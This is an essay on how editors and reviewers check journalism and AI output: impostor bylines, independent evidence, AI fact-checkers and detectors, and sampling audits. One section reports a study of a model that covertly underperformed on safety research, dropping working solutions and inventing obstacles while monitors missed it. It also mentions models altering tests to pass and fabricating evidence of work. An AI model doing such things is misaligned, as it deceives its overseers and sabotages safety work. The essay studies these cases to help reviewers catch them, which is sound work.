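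The case is unusual because the article was accurate. Its interviewees were real and had corresponded with its author, so the article could have passed both a claim-by-claim check and a round of callbacks. Neither check verifies the byline.

The fraud was exposed because editors at several science magazines, including Nature, received pitches from the impostor and contacted the real Williams. She posted a warning on LinkedIn, and an editor at Science saw it in mid-September. Like Moreno, the editors who contacted Williams had used a channel that the impostor did not control.

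There was no real "Daniel Robson" to contact. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian policy magazine, removed an article under that name after it could not resolve concerns about his identity. Kestler-D'Amours (2026) reports in *Canadian websites take down articles written by suspected fake, AI-generated persona* that several other sites also removed his work. Türkiye Today (2026) adds in *Fake AI columnist dupes Canadian press to target Moroccan dissidents* that he communicated by email and rarely phoned.

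His author page at Policy Options described him as an independent Canadian journalist specialising in extremism, terrorism and crime. An editor elsewhere who found the page could reasonably have assumed that a serious magazine had already checked who he was. Each publication so serves as a credential for the next, even if no editor has met the writer.

The same thing happens with experts. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared in the media more than 30 times within months, including in Forbes and Vice. *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) reports that her online profiles all led back to the website of a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits. All those appearances therefore relied on one unverified identity, much as the 29 articles about coffee in Der Spiegel's archive may have relied on one mistake.

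A familiar publication may also have fake writers. Press Gazette reports that a marketing company took over The Escapist and two other gaming sites, dismissed staff, and replaced them with AI writers that had false photographs and biographies.

### How long the warning signs will last

Editors have caught these writers by several signs, but most of the signs are easy to remove once impostors know about them.

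| Warning sign | Where it helped | How an impostor can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details in another name | Wired, Mississippi Free Press | Use a matching account, or ask for no fee |
| Refusal of a video call | Undark, a science magazine | Agree to the call |
| No trace outside the person's own profiles | "Dr Nicolaou" | Make more profiles, or borrow a real name |
| A denial from the real person | Caroline Williams | Invent a person instead |

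Payment details are probably the most durable of these, because banks generally check who is opening an account. But they tend to arrive after an editor has accepted the work, so editors would do better to ask for them when they commission an article. They are also useless against someone who wants influence more than money. If Robson's purpose was to attack Moroccan dissidents, according to Türkiye Today's headline, he could have written without pay.

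Refusing a video call is a much weaker sign. Undark pressed for one with a writer whose pitch, about a Vietnam-era recruitment scheme, was obviously AI-written. She eventually agreed to a voice call, where questions about her work revealed that she did not know the material in her own pitch. The same questions would have exposed her on video. An editor at The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, was nearly certain that one man was not a serious journalist, but he agreed when the editor asked for a video call. Honest people sometimes decline such calls, and software can now alter a face or voice during one.

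Treating a missing record as a warning sign has the opposite fault, because many honest beginners don't have one. Brendan Maher, the features editor at Nature, told Columbia Journalism Review that he now has to be mistrustful of anyone new who approaches him, and that this hurts junior people. A newcomer could instead name a former teacher or editor, and the magazine would contact that person through the university's or newspaper's published number.

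Some personas expose themselves, but nobody should count on that happening often. The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026) reports that in October 2026, the reporters and editors of a site called We News were all sending out error messages.

*Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (Waugh, 2026) describes sites that removed articles because they couldn't verify that the writers were real. This is a lower standard than proving the writers fake, but it seems right for an article that depends on the writer's word. The editor can restore the article if the writer turns out to be real.

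### Why only independent evidence counts

Only independent evidence, meaning evidence the checker obtained by a route the writer did not supply or control, should count towards a decision to publish. Notes, phone numbers and websites from the writer are still useful as leads, because the checker can use them to work out which company to look up or which person to find.

The reason is that evidence helps only if it would probably look different had the writer invented the story. Suppose that 2 in 100 articles of a certain kind rest on an invented company. Honest writers supply complete notes 70% of the time, and fabricators, who know that checkers want them, 95% of the time. Among articles with complete notes, the share with an invented company is

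(0.02 × 0.95) ÷ (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.70) = 2.7%

so the notes have made invention slightly more likely. Now suppose the checker searches the state's company register, which fails to show 2% of real companies and 99% of invented ones. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the company is invented rises from 2% to 50%. If a separate search of tax records fails at the same rates and also finds nothing, it rises to 98%.

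These figures are made up, and the second search adds that much only if the two registers would miss a real company for unrelated reasons. A misspelt name would make both searches miss it, so the checker has to confirm the spelling first. But good notes give a checker no reason to trust a story if fabricators supply them at least as often as honest writers do, and Landau's testimony suggests that Glass's notes were better than most.

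Independent evidence can also be wrong. The California court, which had no reason to mislead anyone, mistakenly wrote that "Hack Heaven" appeared in George, another magazine Glass wrote for. A checker who relied only on the judgment would have repeated the error.

### When a model reports on its own work

Glass needed a night to produce his notes, newsletters and website. A model can write the same material in minutes, so a thick file of supporting documents no longer suggests that anyone did the work. The same caution applies to a model's account of a task it has carried out, including any summary of results, because the model wrote that account itself.

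A reviewer has to check whether the evidence behind a report is real. Suppose the local newspaper in Quillhaven receives 600 letters about the library closure and asks a model to count how many oppose it. The model reports 412 and attaches a spreadsheet with a verdict on every letter. The spreadsheet looks thorough, but it could be fabricated, as Stephen Glass's notes were.

The system's log is a better place to start. If it shows that the model opened only 150 of the letters, the other 450 verdicts have no basis. The system must generate the log and store it where the model cannot change it, because a list of steps that the model writes in its own report could be fabricated like the rest of the report.

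The next step is to check the original files. The newspaper has the letters, so an editor can pick ten at random, read them and compare them with the spreadsheet. The invented verdicts will often be right by luck, because most letters oppose the closure. If two-thirds of them are right, and the other verdicts are all correct, a quarter of the spreadsheet is wrong, and checking ten letters will reveal at least one mistake about 94% of the time.

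The editor can also have someone repeat the count from the original letters without seeing the first answer. A second run by the same model is weaker evidence because it may skip the same letters, and its log needs checking too. For software, the reviewer should rerun the tests on a clean copy with the original test files. Otherwise, a test that the model altered to make it pass will pass again.

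A log can prove that an experiment took place, but not that it was sensible, and rerunning the experiment will reproduce any flaw in its design. To find out whether a method works, a reviewer should test it on data the model has never had access to.

### Whether models only make mistakes

Checking for deception may seem excessive for a model. Glass wanted to impress his parents and colleagues, whereas a model that invents a reference has usually just filled a gap. If models only make mistakes and never deceive, checks for honest error should be enough, and a reviewer could trust a model's account of its work about as much as a careful colleague's.

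*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives good reason to doubt this. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research, without saying that it was doing worse work. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was framed as research into making models more capable, and about 10% when it was framed as safety research. Lack of skill can't explain the gap, because the tasks were matched. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

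If a model drops a working solution and reports an obstacle that does not exist, the report is false, whatever caused it. Unlike most slips, it also gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking. Someone checking for honest errors would review the code the model submitted and probably accept its explanation for the missing part.

A model might also do worse work on one kind of task than on another without reporting it, which would be very hard for a reviewer to notice. If the model completed 16% of the graded items on one kind and 10% on the other, the reviewer would need about 490 items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, assuming the items are independent. With a single task, the reviewer can instead check a reported obstacle like any other claim, by trying the step that the model reported as impossible. The reviewer can also search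 the log for an earlier version that worked and ask why the model dropped it.

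## Using AI models and detectors as checkers

Checking a long draft by hand takes hours, so an editor may want software to help. People call at least four different tools "AI checkers," and each misses different errors.

| Tool | What it does | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | Answers again from the same training | Mistakes it learned in training |
| A different model | Answers from its own training | Mistakes common to both models' training text |
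| A model with search | Finds sources and compares the claim with them | Mistakes and fabrications in those sources |
| An AI-text detector | Estimates whether a model wrote the text | Any false statement, because it doesn't assess truth |

### Asking the same model again

Models choose words partly at random, so asking a model the same question several times, in separate conversations, can show how often its answers agree. This check works better for some mistakes than others. When Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model for a birthday, it gave three different dates in three attempts, so anyone who asked more than once would have had reason to doubt the answer. But a model will probably repeat a mistake every time if the mistake is common in its training text, as the claim that coffee ranks second among traded commodities may be.

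*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how far to trust an answer that a model gives repeatedly. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course put hard questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 times each. On science questions with four possible answers, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The 48% figure is out of date, because GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and current models are much more accurate. The largest model was also more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but slightly less accurate, and this comparison is more likely to hold for newer models.

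Agreement was somewhat informative in every test. It was a better guide on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999 and wrong answers seldom match by chance. References are similar because a model can invent any number of titles, which probably explains why repetition was such a good sign that a reference was real in Naser's audit. An editor can use disagreement as a warning, but shouldn't approve a claim just because the model repeated it.

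### Asking a different model

A second model may have learned the same mistakes, because developers train on much of the same public text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the risk. Suppose two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

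p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept 5 in every 1,000 false claims. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. With those correlations, both models would accept about 29 in every 1,000 if they were from the same family and about 22 if they were from different families. Using another developer's model helps a little in this example, but the two models would still share more than four times as many errors as they would if their errors were unrelated.

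Even that small gain was unreliable in their experiments on 15 models of various sizes. They used two methods to estimate each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairs of models from different families accepted the same false claim slightly less often than pairs from the same family by one method (8.9% against 9.8%), but slightly more often by the other (8.9% against 8.4%). An editor choosing a second model should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

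When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The test paired each claim with its opposite, so half the claims were false. The share would be lower in a mostly accurate draft.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, so the vote often overruled a correct model. A checker would do better to look up every claim the models disagree on than to count votes, although 15 models could disagree on many claims.

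Using more accurate models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate ones were more likely to agree than weaker ones. Multiple-choice tests exaggerate this agreement because they offer only a few wrong answers, but models also invent some of the same things when they write freely. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of code in the Rust programming language, 55% of the invented module names appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25% of other inventions. Module names tend to follow conventions, which may lead different models to the same guess. Invented references seem to vary more, so agreement between models is better evidence for a reference than for a module name or a popular belief.

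Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The editor asks a model whether a claim is true and, separately, whether its opposite is true, such as "the saving is more than 13% of the budget" and "the saving is 13% or less". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one also passes, so the check can't distinguish it from a model that is right.

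### Judging a news report by reading it

A model can also read a passage and estimate whether someone made it up, but this can work badly with recent news. Some forecasting systems have a language model read the news before it predicts a share price or an election. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (November 2026), Zhang and Stadie gave such models one invented report. Among forecasts that had initially contradicted the report, 82% reversed on stock questions and 74% on questions from prediction markets.

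They then tested whether the models could have recognised the fabrication. Each of the 195 sets they used had five passages, one of them fabricated. They showed four models each passage by itself, gave the date, and asked whether the passage was fabricated.

| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
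| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

The models had high detection rates, but they also flagged a lot of genuine news. They had no search tool in this test, and the events took place after their training ended, so they could not check whether a reported event had happened. Real news could therefore look as doubtful as invented news.

The result changed when Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated. The models then identified it in 94% of the sets, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The fabricated passages must have differed from the genuine ones in some way that the models could detect.

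Flagging fabricated passages requires a cutoff, while naming the most doubtful one requires only a ranking. Suppose a model rates how doubtful five passages look from 0 to 100, giving the genuine ones 35, 45, 60 and 70 and the fabricated one 90. If it flags everything above 50, it wrongly flags two genuine passages, but if it only has to name the most doubtful passage, it is right. The models were fairly good at ranking passages and poor at choosing a cutoff. Seeing the five passages together may also have helped, because the models could compare them. But an editor doesn't know how many passages are fabricated, so can't tell the model.

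The models did much worse when only part of a report was false. Zhang and Stadie changed one fact in each of 46 genuine articles and ran them through a filter, in which a model removed any passage it judged to be fabricated. The filter had removed 99.7% of the wholly invented articles but removed only 35% of the altered ones. It also removed 34% of the genuine passages, so it could barely tell altered articles from genuine ones. Models summarizing a real document usually make this kind of error, giving one false figure among many correct ones.

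### What false alarms cost

Even a checker that catches nearly every fabrication can produce mostly false alarms if fabrications are rare. Suppose an editor has 1,000 passages, 20 of which are fabricated. A checker that catches 95% of fabrications will flag 19 of them. If it also flags 46% of the 980 genuine passages, it adds about 451 false alarms.

| | 46% false-alarm rate | 2% false-alarm rate |
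|---|---|---|
| Fabricated passages flagged | 19 | 19 |
| Genuine passages flagged | 451 | 20 |
| All alerts | 470 | 39 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 4% | 49% |
| Time to investigate, at 20 minutes each | 157 hours | 13 hours |

Der Spiegel's checker spent twenty minutes on the coffee sentence. With a 46% false-alarm rate, staff would have to investigate about 25 alerts to find one fabrication, and they would probably stop taking the alerts seriously long before they found it. With a 2% rate, about half the alerts would be right. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add only one true alert, so an editor comparing tools should ask about false alarms first.

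Asking the model to pick the fabricated passage from each set of five wouldn't solve the problem. If the editor divided the 1,000 passages into 200 sets, at least 180 would contain no fabrication, and the model would still have to flag a passage in each of those.

The checker's result is more informative when it doesn't flag a passage. With a 46% false-alarm rate, about 530 passages go unflagged and only one of them is fabricated, so the chance that an unflagged passage is fabricated is about 0.2%, down from 2% before the check. An editor short of time could reasonably leave those passages until last. This holds only for the kind of fabrication the checker is good at catching. If the 20 bad passages were real reports with one altered fact, and the checker performed like Zhang and Stadie's filter, about 13 of them would go unflagged.

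### Searching for evidence

A model with a search tool writes queries, opens the results and compares them with the claim. It can find information about events after its training and show the checker the passage behind its verdict. That makes it the most useful of the four tools for checking facts, although it inherits any errors in the sources it finds.

As part of his audit, Naser had GPT-4.1 mini search the web for 225 references that a search of scholarly catalogues had already sorted into three groups of 75, classed as confirmed, probably real and hallucinated. The model classed all of the confirmed references as real, along with 71 of the probably real ones. It also found 8 real works in the hallucinated group, which an editor relying on the catalogues alone would have thrown out. This test compared two automated methods, so it can't reveal mistakes that both made.

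*CiteAudit* (2026) attributes the extra finds to web search, which reaches sources that bibliographic databases don't cover. But Szeider's test showed that a good database is safer for copying details.

A search can also return the fabrication itself as evidence. The AIA Forecaster, one of the forecasting systems in Zhang and Stadie's study, uses ten models that each search the news and make a forecast. Another model, the supervisor, compares their forecasts and can run its own searches. In 29% of the runs with a fabricated article, the supervisor wrote in its reasoning that the event rested on a single wire report or was missing from other coverage. But it replaced the other models' forecast only when its confidence was high. When the system found its own articles, the supervisor replaced the forecast in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast towards the fabrication. In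 all 11, the supervisor's own searches had returned the fabricated article.

The supervisor's task was to improve a forecast, and it had no instructions for handling a thinly sourced event. A newsroom can set a rule that if a search finds only one report of an event, or several that all copy the same report, the tool should mark the claim as unconfirmed and pass it to a person. This will delay some true stories, since a genuine exclusive also appears in only one place at first.

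### What a detector measures

An AI-text detector estimates whether a person or a model produced the wording. Pangram, a widely used detector, is a model trained on examples. Ronacher (2026) explains in *Interpreting Pangram* that its developers start with texts by people, then have a language model write new texts on the same topics and edit parts of the originals. Pangram learns from these examples to label passages as human, AI or a mixture. The developers claim that it wrongly flags human writing 0.0041% of the time and misses 0.34% of AI text. If those rates hold in ordinary use, false alarms are extremely rare, but a correct alert shows only that a model had a part in the writing.

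Two newspaper columns from August 2026 show the uses and limits of AI detectors for editors. The Financial Times published a column against American tariffs by Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist. Saunders (2026) reports in *No One Has Run the AI Studies* that a political scientist then posted a scan from Pangram, an AI detector, that rated the column above 70%. The newspaper added a note saying that AI had condensed a longer draft and that the newspaper's code prohibits AI in the writing process. Hausmann said he hadn't known about the rule. The note mentioned no factual error, and Drezner (2026) writes in *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI* that the column drew on research Hausmann had been doing for more than 20 years.

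Later that month, *The Wall Street Journal* published a column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticising the US Treasury's interventions in the bond market. Pangram classed it as AI writing too. When a reporter asked him about it, Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI" (Welch, 2026, *Billionaire Admits Wall Street Journal Op-Ed Was Written Using AI*). The opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the column, saying the question was whether it reflected the author's original argument and whether the author had the standing to make it (Peck, 2026, *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex*). The newspaper said Druckenmiller had broken no policy, and it didn't tell readers about the AI (Nover, 2026, *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*).

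Pangram correctly detected that AI had contributed to both columns. The newspapers reacted differently because they had different rules. Neither result showed whether the figures on tariffs or bond yields were correct. Someone has to look the figures up to check that.

Authorship and truth can come apart in either direction, as cases from earlier show.

| | Accurate | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | Ordinary careful reporting | Stephen Glass's "Hack Heaven" |
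| A model apparently wrote much of it | The Science article under Caroline Williams's name | The newspaper reading list of nonexistent books |

A perfect AI-writing detector would have passed "Hack Heaven" and flagged the Science article. AI writing is also becoming too common for a flag to be much help in judging accuracy. In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) ran the detector Pangram on economics papers and found almost no AI writing in those from 2022. By 2026, it flagged at least one 300-word passage in almost half the papers on one large preprint server. A detector that analyzes long passages may also miss one invented quotation in an article written by a person, such as the false Poilievre remark that reached print.

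Detectors can also miss machine-written fabrications. In Zhang and Stadie's study, a model wrote all the false articles, but the detector they tried rated only about a third of the stock articles, and few of the others, as unlike genuine news. They had already screened the articles for style, which probably made detection harder.

A detector is still useful for enforcing a rule about authorship. Tobitt reports that the Australian site Crikey, which had a strict AI policy, removed a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in editing. A detector can also give an editor a reason to question an unknown freelancer whose supposed eyewitness report looks machine-written. But someone reviewing a model's output already knows that a model wrote it, so a detector gives them no useful information.

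A program can instead learn to predict whether a reference is real. Naser trained one on 27 features of the citation itself, such as the number of authors and the length of the title, and it was right 79% of the time. That is impressive for a program that uses only the form of a reference, but looking the reference up is quick and gives much better evidence.

### Checking more than a desk can

The Online News Association's case study *Enhancing Fact-Checking with AI at Der Spiegel* describes an experimental tool that highlights possible errors in an article and provides sources. A checker pastes in the article and investigates the highlighted errors. The case study gives no accuracy figures. The association also publicised the tool in *Der Spiegel Is Fact-checking With AI* (2024), when it was still a trial version.

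The magazine could measure the tool's accuracy by running it on the unchecked versions of its own marked manuscripts and counting how many of the errors it finds and how many correct statements it flags. Manuscripts not yet published would make the fairest test, because the tool might find the corrected version of a published article through a web search.

Der Spiegel also planned to let the tool search the magazine's press archive. The archive should help with names and dates, but the search could turn up the 29 articles that repeated the mistake about coffee.

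Even so, an imperfect tool may be far better than the checking most articles get now. A tool that finds half the errors in an article nobody would otherwise have checked would give readers a more accurate article, as long as it raises few enough false alarms for an editor to handle.

Software can also repeat checks that are too tedious for people. Few checkers would start again from page one after every round of editing, but a program can compare every quotation in a book with its source each time the text changes. If Rosenbaum's AI did alter correct quotations while editing, such a program could have caught the changes the same day.

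A desk with only two hours to check a draft could ask the tool for the 20 most doubtful claims and work down the list, since the models in the forecasting study ranked passages much better than they judged them one at a time. The 94% accuracy on sets of five may not carry over to a long article. Gorbett and colleagues trained a program to rank claims that two models had both accepted. On familiar kinds of data, it ranked a false claim as more doubtful than a true one about 82% of the time, but on new datasets such programs did so only 64% to 66% of the time.

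Some claims will stay near the top of the list however well the tool searches. If Mayor Farrowby called the library decision "the hardest vote of my career" in a private interview, no search will find the remark. A search would also find nothing if a model had invented the quote, so someone still has to ask her whether she said it.

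## Auditing published work by sample

Some errors get past every checker, with or without software, and newsrooms mostly hear about them when someone complains. An audit is a later check of finished or published work, often on a random sample. It measures accuracy much better than the number of complaints or corrections does, because the auditor doesn't wait for a reader to object.

The number of corrections a newsroom publishes mostly shows how hard it looks for errors. The New York Times printed an average of one a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. The newspaper had begun inviting corrections by email and a toll-free number, so it heard about more mistakes, and Slate's press columnist didn't think it had become less accurate. Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, writes in Nieman Reports that after National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy on mistakes,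 it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years.

### Asking the people named in the stories

Maier and Philip Meyer ran the largest survey of this kind. Their researchers clipped every local, bylined story from the main news and feature sections of each newspaper, usually until they had 400. They sent each story to one person named in it who had first-hand knowledge of the events, and asked them to list any errors. According to Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007), the researchers sent nothing out until the full set was complete, so that reporters wouldn't know anyone was watching.

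Published accounts disagree about whether the survey covered 14 newspapers or 22. Maier's 2005 paper covers 14, which Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, list by name. The researchers sent out 4,800 stories for it and received 3,287 answers, a response rate of 68%. The figure of 22 appears to be the size of the wider project. Maier's follow-up study used newspapers in Tallahassee and Wichita that are not among the 14, so the project must have been larger than the paper. (The News Literacy Project's *Did You Know?* gives 122, presumably a slip.)

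The people named in the stories found at least one error in 61% of them. In 48% they found a factual error, most often a misquotation. Another 13% had only what the researchers call subjective errors, such as a distorted emphasis or a missing fact. Most of the errors were small, with an average severity of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. The result was similar to those of seven earlier American surveys, listed by Jonathan Stray on his blog, which had found errors in 41% to 60% of stories.

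Only about one in ten people who found an error had told the newspaper. Many thought the mistake was too small to matter, while others thought a correction would do little good or feared the newspaper would retaliate.

Maier then looked at 1,220 stories with factual errors in ten newspapers, which had published corrections to 23 of them. In 130 cases the person named in the story had complained, and four of those complaints led to a correction. Counting complaints would therefore have alerted a newspaper to roughly one flawed story in nine, and counting corrections to one in 53.

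These figures rely on sources to judge what counts as an error. In *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast asked reporters about the mistakes their sources alleged, and the reporters disputed most of them. People sometimes regret a remark and say they were misquoted. But sources also miss errors about anything they don't know, and they rarely blame themselves. In the American survey, they blamed false information from a source for the errors in only 0.9% of stories.

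Porlezza and colleagues cite Irish researchers who checked 54 newspaper items themselves, without relying on sources, and found errors in 29, or 54%. The sample is small, but the error rate is similar to those in the surveys, which suggests that the surveys are not wildly wrong.

Porlezza and colleagues repeated the survey with five Swiss newspapers and five Italian ones. Half of the Swiss sources answered, and they found factual errors in 60% of stories, compared with 48% in the American survey. They also rated the errors as slightly less serious, so they may simply have been stricter readers. Only 15% of the Italian sources answered, so their figure of 52% is very weak evidence.

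An auditor of model output should also check what the text left out. Kent State University researchers surveyed people who had appeared in Cleveland television news and found that they thought the individual facts were mostly right but were much more critical of the stories as a whole, according to NewsLab's *They identified someone else with my name on the screen*. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports the same weakness in AI chatbots, which can get facts right but fail on context and judgement.

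Complaints are likely to be even rarer for model output. People who ask for a summary usually haven't read the document, so they can't easily tell whether the summary is right, and people misquoted in it may never see it.

### Contacting sources after publication

Lucas Graves, of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, suggested after the Relotius affair that newsrooms should routinely contact some sources after a story is published, even if nobody has objected. In a Washington Post article reprinted by the Bangor Daily News, he said this could improve later reporting and expose the occasional fabrication. Relotius wrote mostly about people abroad who had no access to Der Spiegel, so he had little to fear from complaints. The people Jayson Blair wrote about for The New York Times seldom complained either.

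Calling people after publication has some advantages over calling them before. There is no deadline, and the writer can't object that a call might frighten off a source or give away the story. The person called can also read the exact words in print, whereas a checker at The New Yorker would share only the substance before publication.

Maier's method needs one change to catch fabrication. About a third of the people in his survey never replied, and he could reasonably leave them out. An auditor looking for invented sources has to include the people who don't reply, because some of them may not exist.

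Graves also cautioned that outright fabrication is too rare to justify reorganising all checking around it. This seems right for human reporters. Suppose one article in 1,000 contains an invented source and each check takes half an hour. The newsroom would spend 500 hours to find one fabrication, and it could prevent far more errors by spending that time on names and figures.

His argument depends on fabrication being rare, which isn't a safe assumption for a model. Models still invent a substantial share of the references they give from memory, and Rosenbaum's book went to print with 26 bad quotations. Lists of known cases, such as Tobitt's, can't be used to calculate a fabrication rate because they leave out clean articles and unnoticed fabrications. The rate also depends on how people use the model. At Berlingske, the consultant who examined the suspended journalist's other articles found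 no other inventions of that kind.

An editor who receives drafts from a model should therefore check every quotation before publication and use an audit to measure the errors that still get through. A program can do most of the quotation checking. If the audit finds almost nothing for months, Graves's caution applies there too.

### Fifty-three newsletter posts

In 2026, the freelancer Menno van den Bos reported a Dutch write-up to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). According to CJR, the post quoted eight people from one issue of the magazine, but van den Bos couldn't find the quotations there or anywhere else. The writer was Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC and former head of the publisher Mediahuis's Irish division. He was writing a newsletter about journalism and democracy as Mediahuis's "Journalism and Society" fellow.

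Van den Bos investigated the rest of the newsletter for NRC. He found that 15 of the 53 posts contained quotations that didn't appear in the publications Vandermeersch cited. The Irish Times' *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media* (2026) quotes NRC's finding that there were dozens of such quotations, and that seven of the people quoted denied making the statements. The denials are the stronger evidence, since a quotation missing from the cited source could still have come from elsewhere.

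In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch explained that he had used AI tools to summarise reports and worked from the summaries. He said he had attributed words to people as quotations when he should have presented them as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted replied in CJR that her quote couldn't have been a paraphrase because she had said nothing of the kind.

He had also learned the year before that two articles contained false quotations, and had left them uncorrected, according to *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026). Those errors were a good reason to check the other articles.

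Van den Bos began with a suspicion, but a routine audit would probably have caught the problem without one. Suppose an editor at Mediahuis had picked five of the 53 posts at random and traced every quotation in them. The chance that all five came from the 38 posts without a bad quotation is

38/53 × 37/52 × 36/51 × 35/50 × 34/49 = 0.175

so the editor would have drawn at least one bad post about 83% of the time. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of bad posts and the size of the sample.

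| Bad posts among the 53 | 5 checked | 10 checked | 20 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 83% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 40% | 66% | 92% |
| 1 | 9% | 19% | 38% |

A small sample finds a common problem quickly but will usually miss a single bad post. Human fabricators are rare, but they tend to fabricate repeatedly, so a small sample of one writer's work can catch them. Stephen Glass's editor concluded that 27 of Glass's articles for The New Republic, about two-thirds of the total, contained fabrications. Two of his articles chosen at random would have included at least one of those 27 nearly 90% of the time. If the 27 had been among 2,000 articles by the whole staff, two chosen at random would have included one less than 3% of the time.

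An audit should take a few articles from each writer instead of sampling from all the writers' articles combined. An audit of a model should similarly take a few outputs from each kind of task, because a model that copies figures accurately may still invent quotations.

### What a clean sample shows

If an auditor checks 60 quotations and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, the chance of drawing 60 accurate quotations would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Statisticians usually set the cutoff for this probability at 5%, which gives the rule of three. After n checks without an error, the highest plausible error rate is about 3 ÷ n.

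| Quotations checked, none false | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a newspaper prints 1,000 quotations a month and a sample of 60 contains no false ones, roughly 50 of the 1,000 could still be false. The true number may well be zero, but the sample can't show that.

The rule assumes that the quotations are independent, but those in the same article seldom are, because a writer who trusts an AI summary may take several false quotations from it. If the editor at Mediahuis had checked 60 quotations by taking ten from each of six posts, he would have had a 12% chance of drawing only clean posts, even though more than a quarter of all the posts were bad. It is safer to take one or two quotations from each of many articles than to take them all from a few.

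A clean result also goes out of date when the developer updates the model or an editor rewrites its instructions, because the newsroom no longer uses the system it checked.

When the auditor does find errors, he can estimate the error rate and track it over time. Stray proposes that newsrooms do this continuously. In his example, a newsroom that publishes 1,000 stories a month checks 60 of them, about two a day. He puts the margin of error at about 10 percentage points either way, but it is nearer 12 if half the stories contain an error. If the newsroom compared only one month with another a year later, a fall in the error rate from 50% to 35% could be chance. The fall would be clear with three months of checks at each end.

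### Choosing what to check

Some newsrooms publish too much to check everything by hand. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) describes a business news site where one person publishes more than 50 stories a day. If each check took half an hour, checking them all would take more than 25 hours of work a day.

Random sampling gives every story the same chance of selection, so the auditor can use the sample's error rate to estimate the whole site's. In risk-based sampling, the auditor first checks the stories most likely to be wrong or most harmful if they are, such as those that accuse someone of a crime or quote people no one else has interviewed. This finds more errors, but the auditor can't treat the sample's error rate as the site's.

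Suppose a site publishes 1,000 stories a month, and 20% of the 100 risky ones and 2% of the other 900 are flawed. That makes 38 flawed stories, or 3.8%. An auditor who checks 100 stories at random will find about four of them. If he checks 50 from each group, he will find about 11, but reporting that 11% of the site's stories are flawed would overstate the rate nearly threefold. To get the right figure, he has to weight each group's rate by its share of all stories: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%.

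Risk-based sampling also depends on the auditor's idea of who is risky. Vandermeersch was 65, had edited two national newspapers and had warned colleagues about exactly this mistake. Relotius had won prizes. An editor ranking writers by risk would probably have put both near the bottom, so some checks should always be random.

The auditor should choose the sample after the writer has finished, as Maier's researchers did. The same applies to a model, because if its instructions say that someone will check a particular batch, that batch may not represent its other work.

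Outsiders can audit published work too, if the sources are public. De Groene Amsterdammer's *Verantwoording bij het onderzoek naar spookbronnen in wetenschappelijke artikelen* (2026) describes how the Dutch magazine and Utrecht University looked for nonexistent references in publications by researchers at Dutch universities. A program can look up references with little effort, so this kind of audit can cover far more papers than one that depends on phone calls.

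### What a correction repairs

A newspaper correction fixes one article, and sometimes leaves copies of it uncorrected. Poynter (2007) warned that uncorrected errors stay in online archives and databases, where later writers find and repeat them. The Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph had also run some of Vandermeersch's posts as articles, and The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) reports that both newspapers took them down.

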